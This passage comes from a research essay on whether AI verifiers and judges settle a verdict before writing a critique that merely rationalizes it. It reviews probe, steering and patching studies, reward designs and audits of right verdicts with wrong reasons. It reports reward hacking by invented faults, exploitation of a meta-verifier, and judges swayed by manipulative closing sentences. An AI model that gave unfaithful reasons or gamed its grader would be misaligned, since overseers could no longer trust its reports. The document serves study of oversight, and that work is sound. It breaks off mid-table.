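The two models without critiques showed no such rise. This suggests that the closing sentence changed the critique, and the critique then changed the score, much as the teacher's note did in the opening section. The result counts against the paper's conclusion that the critique is a rationalization and "not the actual computation that determines the score". If the critique only justified a score the model had already set, the rise should have remained when the critique was removed.

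Because the models were trained separately, learning to write critiques may have changed how the third model reads a response, so that it reacts directly to a confident ending. Its critique could then still be a rationalization. Replacing that critique with the one it wrote for the original response would show whether the critique or the ending itself changes the verdict.

The paper's other evidence also doesn't settle whether the critique explains the verdict. When the experimenters asked the critique-writing model whether a response was gaming it, scores rose by 0.25 on altered responses and 0.21 on genuine ones. This self-check failed, but the failure doesn't show that the critique is a rationalization, because a model can base its verdict on a misleading critique.

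The experimenters also tried to use the model's score to detect altered responses. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random altered response as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. The model's score achieved 0.420, compared with 0.973 for a small classifier trained on about 1,400 examples. The test treats a low score as a sign of manipulation, but this manipulation raises scores. If scores are roughly normal, a rise of 0.20 standard deviations alone gives an AUROC of about 0.44. The result below 0.5 therefore mostly follows from the first finding, although the classifier's success shows that the closing sentences were easy to detect.

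An overseer could spot and discount a line in the critique such as "the response ends with a clear conclusion", but only if the closing sentence affects the score through the critique. These models score whole responses, so applying either account to step verifiers is an inference.

### Verdict first, better-looking reasons

Giving the verdict before the critique can improve the critique. In RaDME, a study of automatic essay scoring, rationales received better ratings when the model gave its score before explaining it.

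An explanation written after a score may fit that score more neatly than one written before it, because the model can select points that support the score it has already given. If it has given an essay 2 out of 6 for organization, for example, it can mention the weak transitions and leave out the strong opening. A model that explains first may list points on both sides before settling on a score.

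ThinkPRM's critiques are untidy in this way. In one, about a small cube cut from the corner of a block, the verifier accepts a claim about surface area, writes "Wait a minute, is this accurate?", tries to work out the solid's shape, and then accepts the claim again. This hesitation may have affected the verdict. A verdict followed by one sentence explaining that the cut removes three faces and exposes three new ones would omit it, though a reader might well prefer the shorter version.

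Better ratings show that the reasons are more plausible, but not that they are more faithful. A model might score an essay by its length and then write a persuasive paragraph about its organization. Raters would probably like that paragraph as much as one from a model that had scored the essay by its organization.

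## Measurements of the verdict inside the model

Most of the experiments so far change a model's text and watch what it writes next. Researchers with the model's weights can also look for a verdict in the numbers the model computes before it writes any critique.

### Activations, probes, steering and patching

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts it. A layer's output for a token is called the token's activations at that layer. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers, each of which outputs 4,096 numbers per token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, which ends with the model producing probabilities for the next token. The activations at the end of "3x = 6" can reflect the previous line, "3x − 6 = 12", but nothing later in the text.

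A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from these numbers. As a simplified example, suppose a step verifier had only two numbers per token. At the last token before the critique, the numbers average (3, 1) for steps the verifier then marks incorrect and (1, 2) for steps it then marks correct. The difference between these averages, (2, −1), is a direction. To score a step, the probe multiplies the step's two numbers by 2 and −1 and adds the results. The average incorrect step scores 6 − 1 = 5, and the average correct step scores 2 − 2 = 0. A new step with activations (2.5, 1) scores 4, which is closer to 5 than to 0, so the probe predicts "incorrect".

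Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding (2, −1) to (1, 2) gives (3, 1), which changes the average activations for a correct step into the average for an incorrect one. Patching copies activations from one run into another, such as from a run on the flawed step "3x = 6" into a run on the corrected step "3x = 18". In both cases, the experimenter checks whether the verdict changes.

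Most of the probe results below are AUROC scores (AUC for short), for which guessing gives 0.5.

### Readable, influential, used

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) separates three claims about a judge's activations: that a probe can decode some information from them, that changing them changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information to reach its verdict.

A successful probe establishes only the first claim. A probe can probably detect from a verifier's activations whether a step contains a fraction, even if fractions don't affect its verdicts. Steering and patching can establish the second claim, but they may put the model in a state it would never reach by itself, or change the verdict through a mechanism it doesn't normally use. To call a critique a rationalization, we need something close to the third claim, because the early verdict must have fixed the outcome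 in an ordinary run.

### Answers that a probe reads before the reasoning begins

The closest experimental analogue of rationalization comes from models that solve problems. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a statement followed from given premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports was plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and a probe read the model's activations at the colon. For each task, the team built the probe from 500 questions and used it to predict the model's eventual answers to 500 others.

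For each model and task, they also took 50 questions the model had answered correctly and replaced the written reasoning with either dots or a false version that implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | Probe AUC before reasoning | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by false reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
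| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On the anachronism questions, the probe predicted most of the model's wrong answers as well as its correct ones. After reasoning, Gemma 2 2B answered 77.2% of these questions correctly. A probe that detected only the correct answer would therefore have matched the model's answers about 77% of the time, for an AUC of roughly 0.77, whereas the actual AUC was 0.997.

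The probes were weakest on the logic questions, where written reasoning raised accuracy most. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out these answers while they write. But replacing the reasoning with dots rarely changed the logic answers. For Qwen 2.5 3B, it changed none of the 50, although the probe's AUC was only 0.690. The model may have worked out those answers from the question after the point where the probe read its activations. So a weak probe result doesn't show that the written reasoning decided the answer.

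To test the second claim, the team added the probe's direction to the activations at every token the model wrote. For every model and task, this changed answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size. Random directions also changed many answers, up to about half, as expected if the model were reduced to guessing. The difference was clearest in the two largest models. The team acknowledges that the steering continued through the final answer, so part of the effect may come from changing the answer directly.

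The steered models often wrote justifications for their new answers. On one sports question, a model steered towards "yes" wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and accepted a sentence it had correctly rejected. A logic question stated that Mel finished above Ada in a golf tournament. The steered model wrote that this "means Ada finished above Mel" and accepted the statement that Ada finished first.

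GPT-5-mini classified the reasoning in responses where steering had produced a wrong answer. In a random sample of 200:

- 47 confabulated, meaning that they stated something false from which the wrong answer followed.
- 40 stated only true premises, but the answer did not follow from them. One said that limes are the cheapest fruit and then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.
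- 108 stated something false and also drew a conclusion that did not follow.
- 5 counted as sound, presumably by mistake, since the answers were wrong.

When GPT-5-mini classified the same 200 again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time. Incoherent reasoning became more common as the steering got stronger, so many of the 108 may show damage to the model more than an attempt to defend an answer.

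The experimenters forced all of these answers to be wrong, so these rates do not show how often models rationalize in ordinary use. Of the 200 texts, 195 contained a false statement or a conclusion that did not follow, which a careful reader could in principle have objected to. When the early answer is right, a model can defend it with true premises and a valid argument, and a reader has nothing to object to.

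### Models trained to reason

Cox and colleagues got a different result from the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b. The probes predicted its answers much less well, except on anachronisms, and steering changed them barely more than random directions did. Even on anachronisms, where the AUC exceeded 0.9, steering had little effect. On that task, the first claim holds, but the experiment found no support for the second.

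Other work on reasoning models has mixed results. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied the decision to call an external tool. A probe could decode the decision with high confidence before the model acted, in some cases before the first token of reasoning. Steering changed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning often rationalized the change. These results support the first two claims for decisions about tool calls.

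*Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model that decides whether to intervene. A probe applied before the model reasoned predicted its decision with an AUROC of only 0.664, barely better than the 0.631 of a classifier that saw only the text. With reasoning turned off, the AUROC at the same position was 0.997. A model that must answer immediately has to have computed its decision by that point, but a model that reasons first can compute it later. Probe results from judges that give only a verdict are therefore poor evidence of what a verifier that writes a critique first has decided before writing it.

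### Recall questions and hard questions

A single measurement taken before the model writes its first word can't show how the answer develops afterwards. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (*Reasoning Theater*, 2026) tracked the answer through the whole chain of thought in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux (a corrected version of MMLU) and GPQA-Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions).

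At each point, a probe predicted the model's final choice from its activations so far. Another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, identified which choice, if any, the text so far indicated, using only that text. Probes using activations from a single token did little better than guessing, so the team used probes that combine activations from many tokens.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe was accurate from the start, while the text revealed the answer much later. On GPQA-Diamond, predictions from the probe and from the text both began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarize the contrast by comparing how fast the two improve. For example, if the probe's accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.95 over the whole text and the text reader's rises from 0.40 to 0.95, the difference is 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45. A difference near zero means that the answer becomes readable in the text about as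 fast as it does inside the model.

For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind its activations even on the hard GPQA-Diamond questions. The probes establish only the first claim, because the team never altered the activations.

In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked about a print statement in Python 3 and at first favored an option that fits Python 2. The probe's confidence in that option rose to 90%. At step 38, the model wrote about how the two versions differ, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed.

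Visible changes of mind were related to the probe's confidence. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to MMLU-Redux, the probe started with at least 90% confidence in the final answer and never fell below that. These responses contained about 2 reconsiderations, sudden realizations or reversals per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. This twofold difference is a weaker pattern than the paper's abstract describes, which is that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe. Harder questions could also account for some of the difference, because they may produce both more doubt and more rechecking.

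The timing is even less clear. In DeepSeek-R1's answers to MMLU-Redux, a reconsideration was twice as likely in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe as in other ten-step windows. This pattern did not appear on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, changes in the text tended to come before shifts in the probe, and the results depended heavily on window size. A "Wait" in a critique is therefore only weak evidence that the verdict was undecided at that moment.

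### Easy arithmetic and hard proofs

Applying this to step verifiers is an inference, and the answer probably differs from step to step. A large model could judge a step like "3x = 6" while reading it, so such a step should resemble a recall question, and a probe should be able to detect the verdict before the critique starts.

The level of the mathematics doesn't reliably predict how easy a step is to check. "The sequence is bounded, so it converges" is a university-level claim, but a verifier that has memorized the counterexample 1, −1, 1, −1, … can reject it at once. "17 × 24 × 13 = 5,314" is grade-school arithmetic, but checking it takes two multiplications (the product is 5,304). A proof step that requires going through several cases should resemble the GPQA-Diamond pattern more closely, because the verifier needs intermediate results that it may be unable to compute before it writes.

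Of the tasks above, the logic questions that Cox and colleagues used are the most like step checking. The model must judge whether a statement follows from what came before, and it writes its reasons before answering yes or no. The probes' weak results on these questions suggest that small verifiers may not settle even short inferences until they write. Larger verifiers may settle more of them early, since Boppana and colleagues could predict the final MMLU-Redux answer from the start of reasoning more accurately in larger models of the DeepSeek-R1 family.

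Difficulty may not explain everything, however. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) trained probes to detect text written after a model could already give the correct answer. The probes flagged 0.6% of responses to GSM8K's grade-school problems, 1.6% on MMLU-Redux, and 26.7% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if easy questions produced empty reasoning. The studies differ in many ways. Parekh and Goyal used models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with further training on these tasks, and flagged a response only when the probe's score was above 0.9. Still, the rates show that claims about empty reasoning depend heavily on the model and the measure.

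A default verdict could also distort probe results, as it can in the truncation test. If the verifier's activations indicate "correct" for everything except glaring errors, a probe would appear accurate on an ordinary sample but fail on the errors that are hardest to catch.

### What a judge's activations contain

A verdict can also contradict information the model already has. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 open-weight judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark in which the better of two answers looks worse. The judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, even when the experimenters averaged over both orders of the answers. A probe trained on the judges' activations agreed with the labels 84.6% of the time.

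Some of that gap comes from answer length. Always picking the shorter answer would have been right 79.9% of the time on this benchmark, so a probe could do well by learning this. When the team removed the influence of length and other surface features, the probe's accuracy fell to 68.6%. The same procedure with shuffled labels gave 50.7%, so some information about quality remained.

This establishes the first claim for the human label but not for the judge's own verdict, so it isn't evidence that the judges decided early. It does suggest that a step verifier could compute something that distinguishes a flawed step from a sound one, pass the flawed step anyway, and write a critique that omits the flaw. It is uncertain whether this is common in step checking, because the probe's advantage disappeared when judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, which is closer to what a step verifier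 does.

The team then patched activations in 41 judges. The median depth at which patching first reliably changed the verdict was 0.58 of the way up the stack. The team also applied the model's own output stage, with some adjustment, to earlier layers, but could read the verdict this way only from about 0.91 of the way up. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, patching worked at a lower layer than reading did. The patching results establish the second claim, although the team tested only ten depths per judge and estimated them from a small sample.

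The 0.58 is a relative position in the stack of layers during a single forward pass, not a point partway through the judge's response. In a model with 40 layers, it is around layer 23, at the token where the judge is about to give its verdict. If the judge had written a 200-token critique first, it would have completed about 200 forward passes before this one, and the critique could have determined everything that the patch changed. Mukherjee and Sitaram define a judge as something that maps a question and two answers to a verdict, so their set-up has no critique that the decision could precede.

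### Reading bias before the verdict

Activations can also help predict when a cue will distort a judgement. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges score single answers from 1 to 10 after adding irrelevant cues, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. On GSM8K answers, such notes lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by an average of 1.21 points.

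Xu and colleagues estimated a direction for each type of cue from cases where the cue had moved the score by at least two points. Adding the direction to the activations for a clean answer lowered the score, and subtracting it from the activations for an answer with the cue brought the score back near its original level. Random directions of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect. This establishes the second claim, but Xu and colleagues say it doesn't show that the judge normally relies on this direction.

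The same directions predicted which answers would lose at least one point. On three benchmarks not used to find the directions, the AUC was 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. Detecting whether an answer contained a cue was much easier, with an AUC of about 0.97, and the probe on the judge's activations detected many cues that didn't change the score.

By default, these judges wrote no reasons before the score. The team found the same overall pattern of penalties when the judge reasoned first, but ran the internal tests on judges that didn't. We therefore don't know whether a cue would change the score by changing the reasoning.

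*Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested whether a judge comparing two responses would pick the other one if their order were swapped. The judges wrote brief reasoning first, then a confidence rating and a verdict. Across four judges and 534 pairs, the choice changed 31% to 50% of the time. A probe that read the activations just before the first verdict predicted these changes with an AUROC of 0.621 to 0.850. This was 0.062 to 0.113 higher than a baseline that combined the stated confidence, the verdict's probabilities, the response lengths and the choice itself.

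The probe read these activations after the reasoning, so they may reflect what the judge had just written. Shaik and colleagues claim only that the information is decodable. A second probe at the last token before the reasoning would show whether the sensitivity to order existed before the judge wrote it. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) probes problem-solving models at that earlier point to predict whether they will rationalize a hinted answer. The same design would suit a step verifier given a planted cue.

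### An experiment on a step verifier

No published study appears to probe a step verifier just before its critique and then steer it. *HSRM* (2026) reads activations at the ends of steps, but from the model solving the problem.

Such an experiment could use several hundred steps from ProcessBench, split evenly between sound and flawed ones, as in the cue test. The verifier should see the solution only up to the step under test, so that the activations before the critique can't reflect later steps or the final answer. The probe would predict the verifier's own verdict from the activations at the last token before the critique. No problem would appear in both the training and test sets.

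The probe might detect the flaw in a step rather than the verifier's verdict. If the verifier agrees with the experts on 90% of steps, a probe that detects only whether a step is correct will still score about 0.90 at predicting the verdict. Flawed steps that the verifier passes can distinguish the two, because a probe that detects the verdict should predict "correct" for them and a probe that detects the flaw should predict "incorrect". *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar check. Its probe separated ordinary reasoning from corrupted reasoning that the model had recovered from. A follow-up tested the probe on corrupted reasoning without recovery, in case it was detecting only the corruption. A classifier given only the text of the step, as in *Why2Speak*, would provide another baseline.

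The experimenter would then take the sound step "3x = 18" and steer the verifier towards "incorrect". The steering should stop before the first word of the critique so that it can't affect the verdict directly. Steering in random directions by the same amount would show how much change any disturbance of that size causes.

If the verdict changes, the experimenter should remove any sentence that states the verdict from the steered critique, then insert the critique into a run without steering. The table lists the main outcomes.

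| Critique of "3x = 18" | Verdict | In a run without steering, the same critique gives | What this would show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invents an error, such as "12 + 6 is 16" | Incorrect | Incorrect | The early state changed the critique, and the critique is enough to change the verdict |
| Invents an error | Incorrect | Correct | The critique defends a verdict that the early state reached by another route |
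| Confirms that 12 + 6 is 18 | Incorrect | Correct | The early state bypassed the critique, and a reader can see the mismatch |
| Invents an error | Correct | No swap needed | The early state affects what the verifier writes but not its verdict |
| Confirms that 12 + 6 is 18 | Correct | No swap needed | The verifier overrode the early state, or this direction has no influence |

The second outcome would worry an overseer most, because disputing the invented error would not change the verdict. The first is harder to classify because, as with the teacher's note, the critique gives only the last cause of the verdict, here an error invented to fit a conclusion the verifier already favoured. The last outcome needs follow-up tests at other layers and strengths before it counts as evidence that the critique determines the verdict.

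Even a clear result would show only what steering can do. To get closer to the third claim, the experimenter could run the verifier normally on "3x = 6" but remove the direction from its activations instead of adding it. If the verifier then passed the step, and removing random directions had no such effect, the verifier was probably relying on that early signal.

*Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) suggests another control for models that write a rationale and then a claim. The control restricts which tokens the model can draw on, so that the claim cannot bypass the rationale. If a verifier keeps its verdicts under that restriction, its critiques must contain enough information to support them, but it could still have written those critiques to fit an early verdict.

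An early verdict that a probe can read may also be only a first guess. In Cox and colleagues' experiments, probes read the answers to the anachronism and social questions about equally well, with AUCs of at least 0.988. But false reasoning overturned 52% to 78% of the anachronism answers and only 10% to 38% of the social ones. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how easily an answer can be overturned.

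Writing the critique can improve accuracy even when the verifier seems to have settled on most verdicts beforehand. In an invented example, the probe's early prediction matches the final verdict on 180 of 200 steps. If 17 of the other 20 verdicts changed from wrong to right and 3 from right to wrong, writing the critique raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. Some of those 20 apparent changes could instead be errors by the probe. To check, the experimenter could force a verdict at the same point, before the critique, and keep only the steps where the forced verdict also differs from the final one.

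## Training methods, and audits that find right verdicts with wrong reasons

If a verifier settles on a verdict before it writes its critique, its training may be the cause. Developers usually have labels for the steps or answers they train on but no record of the reasoning behind those labels, so they have a language model write the critiques and use the labels either to guide the writing or to decide which critiques to keep. If they then train the verifier by reinforcement learning, they often reward only its verdicts. Both practices could produce verifiers whose critiques have little effect on their verdicts.

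### Critiques written or selected with the label in hand

Suppose a developer tells a model that the step "3x = 6" is incorrect and asks for a critique. The model can probably find the error. On a harder step, it may find nothing wrong and may then invent a fault because it still has to write something. In both cases, the model writes its critique to fit a label it was given.

A verifier that learns to imitate these critiques won't see the label when it judges new steps. But the label influenced the whole of each training critique, so the verifier can predict the text better if it works out the label early. It learns to reproduce

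p(critique | solution) = p(correct | solution) × p(critique | solution, correct) + p(incorrect | solution) × p(critique | solution, incorrect).

A verifier trained this way could learn to rationalize, by picking a label while reading the step and then writing a critique to match. It could also generate text with the same probabilities by checking the step as it writes.

The model that wrote GenRM-CoT's training critiques had a reference solution to compare each step with. GenRM-CoT has no reference solution when it judges a step, so it may learn to write that the right side of "3x = 6" should be 18 without learning to do the addition.

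ThinkPRM's training critiques came from a model that hadn't seen the labels. Khalifa and colleagues then kept only the critiques whose verdicts matched the human label at every step. A critique with bad reasons can still pass this filter if its verdicts are all right, though this is less likely to happen by chance when there are more steps. A model guessing at random gets a single verdict right half the time, but gets six in a row right only once in 64 attempts. However, a model that approves every step will pass the filter on every flawless solution, regardless of the reasons in its critiques.

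*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used label-conditioned critiques differently, as references for checking a judge's reasons rather than as text for the judge to imitate. The judges chose the better of two responses, and Gemini-3-Pro wrote a reference critique for each pair. Where a dataset had only labels, Gemini-3-Pro was given the label and explained it. For HelpSteer3, which also includes human reviewers' written reasons, it combined those reviews instead. A second model compared the judge's reasons with the reference, and the result served both as part of the training reward and as an evaluation score.

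Some of the references used for evaluation are probably rationalizations. When Gemini-3-Pro judged the pairs in the PPE-Preference benchmark without seeing the labels, it agreed with only 62.7% of the labels, so for roughly 37% of the pairs it had to justify a choice it would not have made. On RewardBench2, another of the benchmarks, that share is 8%.

### What a verdict-only reward pays for

In reinforcement learning, the verifier writes its own critiques and earns a reward for each. A verdict-only reward pays for the right verdict and ignores the reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe the weakness of such a reward in a verifier that judges whole proofs. Their verifier first summarizes any faults in a proof and then gives it a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal error. Mathematicians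 had scored the training proofs on the same scale. In the first version, the reward was

reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|),

where "format" is 1 if the output has the required parts and 0 otherwise.

If an expert scored a proof 0 because it relies on a false lemma, a verifier that also gives 0 earns a reward of 1, whether it identifies the lemma or reports a gap that isn't there. Shao and colleagues point out that a verifier can therefore earn the full reward on flawed proofs while inventing their faults.

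Rewarding only the verdict still tends to reduce false critiques when the verdict depends on the critique, because false critiques will often lead to wrong verdicts and lose reward. The less the verdict depends on the critique, the less this reward can improve it. If critiques get worse during verdict-only training while the verdicts stay just as good, whatever the critiques lost was probably not needed for the verdicts.

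### A second model that checks the faults

Shao and colleagues' remedy is a meta-verifier. It reads the problem, the proof and the verifier's analysis, and checks whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score. Experts graded a set of the first verifier's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the team trained the meta-verifier to predict these grades. Its grade then became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

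reward = format × score accuracy × analysis quality.

For the proof with the false lemma, a score of 0 with an invented gap now earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. A score of 0.5 with a perfect analysis earns 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Because the factors multiply, a verifier can't make up for worthless reasons with the right score, or for a wrong score with good reasons.

On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The quality grades came from the meta-verifier, which had also supplied the training reward, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning to exploit the meta-verifier's mistakes. New grades from the experts would show how much the analyses improved. The meta-verifier also has the weakness it is supposed to correct, because its own training rewarded only the format and the grade. It summarizes the problems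 in an analysis before grading it, but it could invent those problems and still earn full reward for the right grade.

### Better analyses with the same accuracy

The analyses may still affect the scores, even though the analyses improved and the scores didn't. A verifier that relied entirely on its analysis could produce the same result. It would give a proof 0 for a fatal error whether the error it cited was real or imaginary. If training led it to cite the real error instead of an imaginary one, the analysis would improve and the score would stay at 0.

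The averages of 0.85 and 0.96 combine flawed and sound proofs, and separate figures for each would be more informative. Suppose a verifier invents a serious fault, and reports no real one, in 20 of 100 flawed proofs but only 2 of 100 sound ones. The invented faults can't explain why it rejected more of the flawed proofs, because something must have led it to invent faults mainly there. It may have detected that a proof was flawed while reading it and then written a fault to fit. If the verifier instead invented faults in 20 proofs of each kind, those faults could be the cause of its verdicts, and it would wrongly reject a fifth of the sound proofs. The first result would still need careful interpretation, because flawed proofs may be harder to follow and easier to misread.

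Shao and colleagues also made the analysis affect a proof's label, regardless of what happens inside the verifier. To label new proofs automatically, they generate several analyses of each proof, and the meta-verifier makes several assessments of each analysis that reports a fault. An analysis counts only if most of its assessments confirm it, and a proof gets a low label only if enough of the lowest-scoring analyses are confirmed. So if the meta-verifier catches an invented fault, that analysis can't lower the label, even if its score was right. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training.

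### How often right choices come with poor reasons

Several audits have measured this problem in judges that compare whole answers. They report very different rates because they use different criteria for a good reason.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared judges' reasons with those of human experts. They sampled 250 pairs of responses from each of four areas of HelpSteer3, had GPT-5 break the human explanations into separate points, and kept pairs with three to seven points. Each judge listed five reasons before giving its verdict, a critique-first format. Another model then matched the judge's reasons to the human points, using each reason and each point at most once. The resulting score, Rationale Consistency, is the average share of human points matched, with partial credit for partial matches.

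In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human list of reasons had four points, including that the first response never named the game and ran over the limit. OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini both chose the second response, as the experts had. The reasons from o3 matched three of the four points, for a score of 75%, but o3-mini scored 0%. It praised the second response's emoji and its heading, which described the advertisements as under 100 characters, but didn't check their length.

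Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 19 models and found that even the best scored only about 0.4. Overall, o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, although the two were about equally accurate. They call this "deceptive alignment", but that term usually describes a model that behaves well during training to hide different goals, which the audit doesn't test for.

The 0.4 is also hard to interpret without knowing how often a second human expert would list the same points as the first. A judge that gives only five reasons can match at most 71% of a seven-point list. The measure also doesn't penalize false reasons, so three matches plus two invented reasons score the same as three matches plus two good points that the humans missed.

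Lai and colleagues measure Spurious Correctness (SC), the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose reasons miss the key points in the reference critique, as assessed by Gemini-3-Pro. The table gives accuracy and SC in percent.

| Judge | HelpSteer3: accuracy | SC | RewardBench2: accuracy | SC | PPE-Preference: accuracy | SC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 88.5 | 36.7 | 65.1 | 62.4 |
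| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 87.9 | 20.1 | 65.2 | 36.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking off | 75.9 | 24.9 | 90.2 | 13.9 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking on | 77.5 | 29.5 | 91.9 | 18.9 | 66.8 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5, thinking on | 76.0 | 11.7 | 92.6 | 3.4 | 64.7 | 6.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 | 92.0 | 1.7 | 62.7 | 1.6 |

The judges have similar accuracy but very different rates of Spurious Correctness. Gemini-3-Pro has the lowest rates, but they mean little because it also wrote the references and made the comparisons. GPT-5's low rates are more convincing. Lai and colleagues checked Gemini-3-Pro's comparisons against human annotators. They report that thinking before the verdict markedly reduces Spurious Correctness. It did for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Qwen3 model, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse with thinking on all three benchmarks.

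*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a third audit, which also used HelpSteer3 but compared judges' critiques with what the human reviewers had written. Critiques were flawed for 26.1% of correct verdicts from Gemini-2.5-Pro, 33.6% from Claude-3.7-Sonnet, and 44.2% from a 7-billion-parameter judge trained to reason. The paper summarizes the range as 20–30%, which is too low for two of the three. Gemini-2.5-Pro's rate is about twice the 12.4% that Lai and colleagues measured for it on pairs from the same dataset, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model.

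In the same study, models solving mathematics problems rarely reached a right answer through an invalid solution. Wang, Wang and colleagues explain that a mathematics problem has many possible answers, while a judge comparing two responses has only two choices and can easily be right by luck. A verdict on a single step also has only two options, so it should be as easy to guess, although this is an inference from judges to step verifiers. Asking for the earliest error in an eight-step solution would leave less to luck, because it has nine possible answers (any of the eight steps, or no error).

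All three audits need something to compare the reasons with. In a small test with 49 critiques, Wang, Wang and colleagues asked language models to judge whether each critique was correct. Without a human critique for comparison, Gemini-2.5-Pro was right 73% of the time and GPT-5-mini 49%. When the models instead measured how well each critique's main points matched those of a human critique, the figures rose to 92% and 86%. A general-purpose model may therefore be a poor meta-verifier unless it has a human critique for comparison or, like Shao and colleagues' model, has been trained on expert grades.

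### Checking a claim or repeating it

Reviewers can also examine what a judge does in its text. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a programming problem or a visual puzzle and a weaker model judge whether the solution was correct. In one format, the judge read the solver's defence of its solution. In the other, it also read arguments from a critic, which could agree or disagree with the solver.

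To distinguish judges that verified a claim from those that summarized it as testimony, reviewers checked whether each judge worked through its own derivation, whether it cited what the others had said, and whether it constructed an explanation for accepting a wrong answer. Judges that do neither may be taking a shortcut, which Elasky and colleagues describe as the main source of errors on the programming problems. The third check comes closest to identifying rationalization, but a reviewer who reads only the text can't tell whether the explanation came before or after the decision.

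Without a critic, the judge gpt-oss-20B verified the solution in 82% of its correct verdicts, but with one it did so in only 31%. For Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 67% to 53%. The three stronger judges verified the solution in 88% to 100% of their correct verdicts, with or without a critic. These rates come from samples of about 20 transcripts per type of outcome on the programming problems.

The two weaker judges were about as accurate with a critic as without one. gpt-oss-20B could therefore judge equally well with far fewer written checks, much as the proof verifier's scores stayed as accurate when its analyses changed. The checks may still have been useful, because the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so the judge could have stopped checking and followed the critic without losing accuracy.

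### Rewarding the reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained judges with a reward that multiplied a score for the right verdict by a score for reasons that matched the human list. The score for reasons is higher when the matches are near the top of the judge's list. If the humans gave four reasons and only the judge's first and third reasons match, that score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 ≈ 0.42. If only its fourth and fifth reasons match, it is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 ≈ 0.16.

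For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward for the right verdict alone. Rationale Consistency then fell from 25.1% to 21.1% on HelpSteer3, and from 23.9% to 16.8% on creative writing. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, Rationale Consistency rose to 37.2% on HelpSteer3 and 25.3% on creative writing, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. The much smaller gain on creative writing suggests that some of what the judge learned was specific to HelpSteer3, which supplied the training data.

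During training, the two kinds of judge earned nearly identical rewards for their verdicts, so the verdict-only judge apparently did not need the detailed comparisons it stopped writing. It may still have relied on its new, vaguer reasons, since a judge that writes "Response B is more detailed" may be choosing by detail.

The team also tried rewarding the reasons alone. The judge then gave verdicts that were inconsistent with its own reasons, even though it wrote the reasons first. Training can therefore produce a judge that writes human-like reasons and doesn't follow them. This is the most direct evidence in these papers about the link between reasons and verdicts, although the paper reports it in a short note without a rate. A reward for the verdict removes the inconsistency, but it can do this by making the verdict follow from the reasons or by making each match the training data separately.

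Lai and colleagues' reward is stricter because the judge earns 1 only if the verdict is right and a second model accepts its reasons. The second model was GPT-OSS-120B in training, so Gemini-3-Pro's evaluation is partly independent, although it still used references that Gemini-3-Pro wrote. The table shows the HelpSteer3 results in percent.

| Training | 8B judge: accuracy | Spurious Correctness | 14B judge: accuracy | Spurious Correctness |
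| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
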